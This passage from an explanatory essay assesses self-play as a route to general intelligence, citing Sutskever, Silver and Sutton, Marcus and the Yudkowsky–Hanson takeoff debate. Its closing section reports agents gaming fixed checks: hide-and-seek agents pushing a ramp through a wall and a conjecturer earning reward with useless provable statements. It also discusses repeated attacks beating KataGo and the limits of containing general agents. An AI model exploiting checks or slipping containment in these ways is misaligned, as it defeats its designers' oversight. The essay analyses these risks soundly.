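Here $E$ is the error that would remain with unlimited computing. For web text, $\alpha$ was 0.123, so ten times the computing removes about a quarter of the error above $E$. Published values for models trained on real text are somewhat lower, at 0.048 to 0.099. The error above $E$ therefore shrinks at a comparable rate with self-play, but this doesn't show that self-play could produce equally good predictions, and the researchers expect $E$ to be higher without real data.

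The learner could also work out some simple tasks from examples, without further training. It reversed strings and looked up paired values almost perfectly. Given examples of addition, it first copied earlier numbers, then began to add part of each number correctly after about four examples and the rest by about eight. The generator found programs that print the Fibonacci sequence (1, 1, 2, 3, 5 and so on) within 512 rounds, while none of 164 million randomly chosen programs did.

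People still chose the programming language, added ten shortcuts for operations that human programmers often need in it, and picked the reward after trying several alternatives. They also tuned settings such as the learning rate on web text and DNA, so real data somewhat influenced the training even though the learner never trained on it.

Self-play could also give ordinary training a head start. A learner that had been through it needed about 320 million tokens of real audio to finish training, compared with 496 million for one that started from random weights, though the difference in final quality was much smaller. That comparison leaves out the computing used for self-play. The largest model had only about 24 million weights, so nobody yet knows whether the gains continue at the size of modern language models. Even if they do, Cowsik and colleagues say that facts about a particular world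 have to come from contact with that world, so a learner could discover the Fibonacci sequence through self-play but not the year Fibonacci was born.

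## The dispute over self-play as a route to general intelligence

A learner that has to get facts from the world can't reach general intelligence by self-play alone. People still disagree about how much of the way self-play could take it. Sutskever's 2017 email gave the boldest answer, which comes down to three premises:

1. An opponent of equal ability always provides a challenge of the right difficulty.
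2. Meeting that challenge takes ever more general intelligence.
3. Nothing in the arrangement limits how far this can go.

If these premises are true, and the agents can meet the challenges they set each other, the agents will become more intelligent without bound. The conclusion doesn't follow without the condition about ability, which is easy to miss.

### What an equal opponent provides

Games are most informative when the players are evenly matched, which solidly supports the premise about difficulty. But a challenge of the right difficulty can still leave out much of what a player needs to learn. KataGo always trained against opponents exactly as strong as itself, and it never learned to defend against the ring trick because none of them tried it.

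Copies of one agent share its blind spots, so designers can use varied opponents instead, as DeepMind did in AlphaStar's league. In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Ilya Sutskever described self-play as a special case of competition among agents, and said competition gives agents a reason to differ. An agent that sees all the others trying one approach to a problem has little to gain by trying it too.

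Suppose nine agents share an approach that works with probability 50%, and a tenth can either join them or try a different approach that works with probability 20%. All the agents whose approach works split a prize of 1 equally. If the tenth agent joins the others, its expected share is $0.5/10=0.05$. If it tries the different approach, its expected share is $0.2\times(0.5\times1+0.5\times0.1)=0.11$, more than twice as much, although that approach is less likely to work.

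Agents' incentive to take different approaches depends on how the designers split the prize, and the agents also have to be capable of different ideas. Sutskever thinks language models from different companies are so alike because the companies pre-train them on the same data. Patel pointed out that making a model's output more random just produces gibberish. Playing against an equal keeps the task suitably difficult, but designers have to ensure that the agents' approaches vary.

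### Whether the learner can meet the challenge

AlphaGo Zero could keep improving by playing itself because its search found better moves than its network suggested, and because the network could forecast the result from any position. Researchers call such a forecast a *value function*, and Sutskever told Patel that it doesn't play a very prominent role in current training. A language model may write thousands of steps of reasoning before anyone grades its solution, and it learns nothing until then. With a value function, it could recognize a dead end partway through, as a chess player recognizes a mistake after losing a piece, and become less likely to try that approach again.

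Patel objected that value functions may not work well for reasoning, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek's paper on its R1 model. There are so many possible lines of reasoning that their value may be hard to predict. Sutskever called this objection a "lack of faith in deep learning" and expects value functions to be used, though he thinks they would only make learning faster. He thinks the fundamental problem is that current models generalize dramatically worse than people.

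### Whether rivalry demands general intelligence

In the same interview, Sutskever gave up much of his early claim. He said self-play between competing agents is "too narrow" because it develops only negotiation, conflict, certain social skills and strategizing. In his 2018 lecture he had suggested that a large enough society of agents should develop language, negotiation, trade and politics. The two lists are similar, but he once saw such skills as a possible start towards general intelligence and now sees them as most of what this kind of training can teach.

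In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the research behind AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, who helped to found the field of reinforcement learning, cite an opposing hypothesis. They argue that a single reward, pursued very effectively, may be enough to produce broad intelligence, because even a simple goal can demand many different skills in a complex environment. A program that ran a shop purely for profit would have to learn about pricing, suppliers, customers and tax, whereas noughts and crosses has an equally simple goal but requires almost no skill. On this account, the breadth comes from the environment, so competing against a rival can make agents more general only if the environment gives them many ways to compete.

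Experiments with language models are some evidence against the claim that self-play is narrow. SPIRAL's models improved at mathematics after playing Kuhn poker, and the Absolute Zero Reasoner improved at it after solving programming puzzles it had written itself. Sutskever was criticizing self-play as people had done it in the past, with competing agents, and a model that writes its own puzzles isn't limited to social skills. But these models' earlier training had included a great deal of mathematics, so self-play may mostly have taught them to use what they had already learned.

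Sutskever also asked Patel to imagine one student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, and another who practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Both men expect the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks today's models resemble the first. Self-play is an easy way to supply the 10,000 hours. OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents fit the analogy, since their long practice at building shelters did not help them with a new building task.

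### Whether anything limits the process

A program can keep improving forever and still have a limit. If it gains 10 points in its first round and half the previous round's gain in each later round, its total gain always stays below 20 points. Self-Guided Self-Play's results in Lean look more like this than like unlimited growth, with a projected limit of about two thirds of the target theorems.

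That estimate was for one small model, and a larger one might have a higher limit. The case for self-play also doesn't depend on unlimited improvement. Perfect play sets a limit in Go, but AlphaZero far surpassed human players. Self-play would still be a route to general intelligence if it could take an agent past people at most intellectual tasks before progress stopped.

According to the summary *Google DeepMind Maps the Path From AGI to Superintelligence* (2026), the company's researchers list several obstacles between human-level and superhuman AI, including a shortage of data, slow real-world experiments, and the difficulty of discovering genuinely new concepts from raw data. Self-play addresses the shortage of data directly, but it can't speed up physical experiments. The concepts that Schut and colleagues extracted from AlphaZero were unfamiliar combinations of known chess ideas.

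In a passage quoted in Faster, Please!'s *A serious paper about the path to superintelligence*, the DeepMind researchers also wrote that predictions of when progress will plateau, and at what level, "will remain difficult and uncertain". A prediction that progress will never plateau is also uncertain.

### How much human knowledge AlphaZero contained

In a 2018 paper, *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of deep learning, disputed that these programs start from nothing. He pointed out that programmers had built the rules of the game into AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, as well as tree search, which the programs did not learn from data. He argued that their success supports giving a system the right machinery at the start, and that other problems may need different machinery.

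DeepMind has removed some of what people supplied. For example, MuZero's search did not use the rules of the game. It still used tree search, but this is a general method that contains no ideas about Go. Sutton would count that generality in its favour, since his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* argues that general methods that use more computing beat those that rely on human knowledge of a subject.

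Marcus's point still weakens the wider case for self-play as a route to general intelligence. Tree search suits board games, but nobody knows what method would serve the same purpose in running a hospital. Taking human games out of the training data therefore removes only some of the human knowledge in a system, and for most tasks this may be the easier part to remove.

### From opponents to experience

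Most real tasks have neither a fast simulator nor a clear winner. Silver and Sutton concede that agents trained on games did not progress from closed problems with one precise reward to open-ended problems with many vaguely defined rewards. They propose replacing games with *experience*, the data agents generate by acting in the world. Agents would still learn by trial and error, and would do so over months or years instead of in short conversations.

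Self-play is one source of experience, but it isn't the main one in their proposal. For example, an agent could learn by adjusting someone's exercise plan and measuring the effect on their sleep and heart rate, with no opponent involved. Evidence that agents can learn from experience therefore doesn't necessarily support self-play.

Silver and Sutton argue that high-quality human data is running out, and that a learner which keeps improving will soon outgrow any fixed procedure for making synthetic data. Their main example is AlphaProof, which began with about 100,000 human proofs and then generated 100 million more. But AlphaProof trained mostly on formal versions of problems people had written, so it didn't need a way to identify what was worth proving.

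In place of a game's clear winner, they propose *grounded rewards*, which measure what an action did in the world. A report from someone who has eaten a cake is better evidence of how it tastes than an expert's opinion of the recipe. Exam results could reward a language tutor, and carbon dioxide levels could reward an agent that works on climate change. If experts instead judged the agent's ideas in advance, it could never learn a strategy that the experts underrate.

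Measurements can also be flawed as rewards. A tutor can raise exam results by drilling old papers, and one agent could hardly detect its own effect on the world's carbon dioxide. Silver and Sutton suggest using feedback from users to adjust how the reward combines different measurements, much as people change the targets they set for each other when they notice someone gaming them. This again relies on human judgement, though they expect a small amount of it to guide a large amount of learning. It doesn't solve the problem of telling which action caused a change.

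Speed is a harder problem. If a medical trial takes six months, a laboratory that runs 1,000 trials at a time would need 22,000 years to collect as many results as AlphaZero got from its chess games. A pretrained agent might need far fewer attempts, as AgentGarten's did in hide-and-seek, but that would presumably be because it had already learned so much from people.

Silver and Sutton also argue that the current reliance on human data imposes a ceiling, because agents "cannot go beyond existing human knowledge". AlphaGo is a counterexample, since it started from human games and still found good moves that professionals would rarely have played. Silver and Sutton's own argument about experts suggests more narrowly that the ceiling comes from using human opinion as the reward. Human examples can still be a useful starting point.

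Hughes and colleagues call open-endedness an essential property of any superhuman AI, and they propose to reach it by building on *foundation models*, large models trained on internet-scale data. Their definition suggests why they think it essential. A system whose output people could always predict would make no discoveries, and people couldn't use a system whose output they could never learn from. A program might still surpass people at every task on a long list without producing endless novelty, unless the list includes science, which would require it to keep making discoveries. Even if superhuman AI does need open-endedness, that doesn't show that self-play can produce it.

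### Ineffable Intelligence

Silver has left DeepMind to pursue his programme at Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that aims to build superintelligence through reinforcement learning. The company raised $1.1 billion at a $5 billion valuation in April 2026, according to *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep* (Kahn, 2026). This was the largest seed round, or first major investment round, by any European company at that point. The six "cofounders" who joined include Wojciech Czarnecki, who led the study that compared games to spinning tops, and two other members of the AlphaStar team.

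The plan centers on *world models*, which The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence* describes as internal simulations that let agents predict the consequences of their actions. The agents would keep learning for months or years, mainly by trial and error instead of from internet text. MuZero, to which Silver contributed, worked in a similar way on a small scale. It could correct errors in its learned model by playing another game, whereas an agent in the world might have to wait months to find out its model was wrong.

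In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Sequoia Capital, an investor in the company, says self-play alone raised AlphaGo Zero from about 3,700 Elo points to over 5,000. But DeepMind changed other parts of the program at the same time. AlphaGo Zero's win over a network of the same design that had learned from human games is better evidence for self-play.

Sutton has doubts about simulation. He has co-founded another company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* reports that they call synthetic data "a big mistake" and think an agent has to keep updating its approximations because the world is far more complex than any simulator. A simulator doesn't have to be complete to be useful, as Gigaflow's driving policy showed, and Ineffable's agents are also meant to keep learning. But the more an agent practises in its own model, the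 more it depends on that model being right, and practising in the world instead gives up some of the speed of self-play.

Other researchers doubt that abandoning language models is necessary. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* reports that many people at OpenAI and Anthropic, and some at DeepMind, still believe these models can go a long way.

News coverage of Ineffable has so far covered its funding, staff and computers but no experimental results. In June, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* that the company would use Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips and had "no product". In September, the company confirmed the six hires to Kahn and declined to comment further. The funding shows investors' confidence in Silver, but it isn't evidence that the method works.

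### What AlphaGo Zero's speed foretold

AlphaGo Zero also revived a disagreement between Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the economist Robin Hanson. In 2008 they had debated whether a single AI project might suddenly pull far ahead of the rest of the world. In October 2017 Yudkowsky cited the program as evidence that this could happen. A fairly simple design had surpassed the best players within days without using the centuries of human knowledge about Go, so he thought other large gains might come just as abruptly.

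Hanson replied that computer science has long produced simple, general tools that beat people at particular tasks, and that one more is little evidence of how many such tools general intelligence will require. If it requires a great many, each new tool makes only a small difference, and no project is likely to jump far ahead.

Events since 2017 have not clearly favoured either side. The method that mastered Go in days did not become general by itself, and Hughes and colleagues credit the later surge in general abilities mainly to internet data. Sutskever told Patel that when one company made an advance, others produced something similar after a while and prices fell. That pattern is closer to Hanson's view. Patel remarked on how normal the "slow takeoff" felt.

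Silver and Sutton point out that a single language model can write poetry, solve physics problems and summarize legal documents. That is a broader range than one would expect if each field needed its own tools. The disagreement also remains open because Yudkowsky was most concerned with what would happen once AI systems could improve themselves, and slow progress before that point would be weak evidence about what comes after it.

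### Self-play in current frontier models

Patel asked Sutskever why there were no public proposals for self-play with language models. In fact the papers on Absolute Zero, R-Zero and SPIRAL had appeared earlier that year, but they described experiments on small models, not on the leading commercial ones. Sutskever answered that self-play "did find a home, but just in a different form", and gave three examples:

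- In *debate*, models argue for different answers in front of a judge.
- In *prover-verifier* training, one model writes solutions and another learns to tell whether they are right.
- A language model that acts as a judge can receive a reward for finding mistakes in another model's work.

Each of these rewards one model for exposing another's errors, much as a Go opponent exposes a player's mistakes. But they lack Go's objective way of deciding the winner, because a debater may win by persuading the judge of something false. Sutskever called them related adversarial methods, "not exactly self-play". He said only that he believed people were using them, and he named no model.

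He also said he had heard that all the companies have teams that keep producing new environments for reinforcement learning. If so, people still do by hand much of the work that self-play was supposed to make unnecessary. He suspects that these teams take ideas from the tests they want their models to do well on, which could explain why models do better on tests than their practical usefulness would suggest.

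None of this shows how much self-play, in any form, went into a particular product. Its contribution to the frontier models of 2025 and 2026 is unknown, so their abilities can't count as evidence for or against self-play.

### Strategies that nobody can list in advance

Self-play's power to surprise, which attracted Sutskever in 2020, is also a safety problem. Before releasing an AI system, people try to think of ways it could go wrong and test for them. If training produces strategies that nobody foresaw, those tests will be incomplete. Baker and colleagues did not predict box surfing in a game they had designed, and a shorter test would have missed it.

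Under Hughes and colleagues' definition, it is almost a logical necessity that testers cannot fully predict an open-ended system, since a system they could fully predict would not be open-ended for them. The definition also requires learnability, meaning that people who have watched the system for longer predict it better. This helps somewhat, but watching takes time, and someone has to do it before the system can cause harm.

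Silver and Sutton accept that learning from experience will increase some risks. Agents that pursue long-term goals by themselves give people fewer chances to step in, and systems that move away from human data and human ways of thinking may be harder to interpret.

A common-sense reply is that designers can limit surprises without predicting them. AlphaZero can only move pieces on a board, however inventive it becomes, and Lean rejects an invalid proof, however strange. An automatic brake keeps a lift from falling, so the engineers who fit one don't have to list every way the cable might fail.

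A fixed check works if the designers have described the forbidden outcome correctly and the barrier holds. In the hide-and-seek experiment, hiders pushed a ramp through the arena's wall. In Self-Guided Self-Play, Lean could not screen out the conjecturer's useless statements, because they were true and provable. A fixed check limits what earns a reward, but agents can still earn it in ways the designers would have ruled out if they had thought of them.

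Such limits also conflict with the aim of general intelligence. A Go program is easy to contain because it can do so little. The agents that Silver and Sutton describe would use computers, control laboratory equipment and advise people about their health, so they would need access to many of the things that a barrier is meant to protect. Harmless surprises in board games are therefore weak evidence that a general agent's surprises would be harmless.

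Silver and Sutton think experience could make AI safer in some respects. An agent could notice that its behaviour upsets people and change it. People could also correct a badly chosen reward step by step. In a well-known story, an AI makes paperclips until it has used up the Earth's resources. Silver and Sutton argue that signs of human concern could lead to a change in its reward long before that. They add that such corrections don't guarantee perfect alignment with what people want. KataGo's history is a reason for caution, because new attacks kept beating the corrected versions. Correction also comes too late if the first failure does serious harm.

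They also suggest that the time physical experiments take could naturally slow self-improvement, since even a drug designed with AI has to go through trials. That is plausible for medicine, but it would not slow an agent that improves at mathematics or programming. If world models became accurate enough to replace some experiments, the delay would shrink further.

Competition can also help testers find failures they would not have thought of, as when Wang and colleagues' adversary found the ring attack. Rewarding a judge for finding mistakes applies the same idea to language models.
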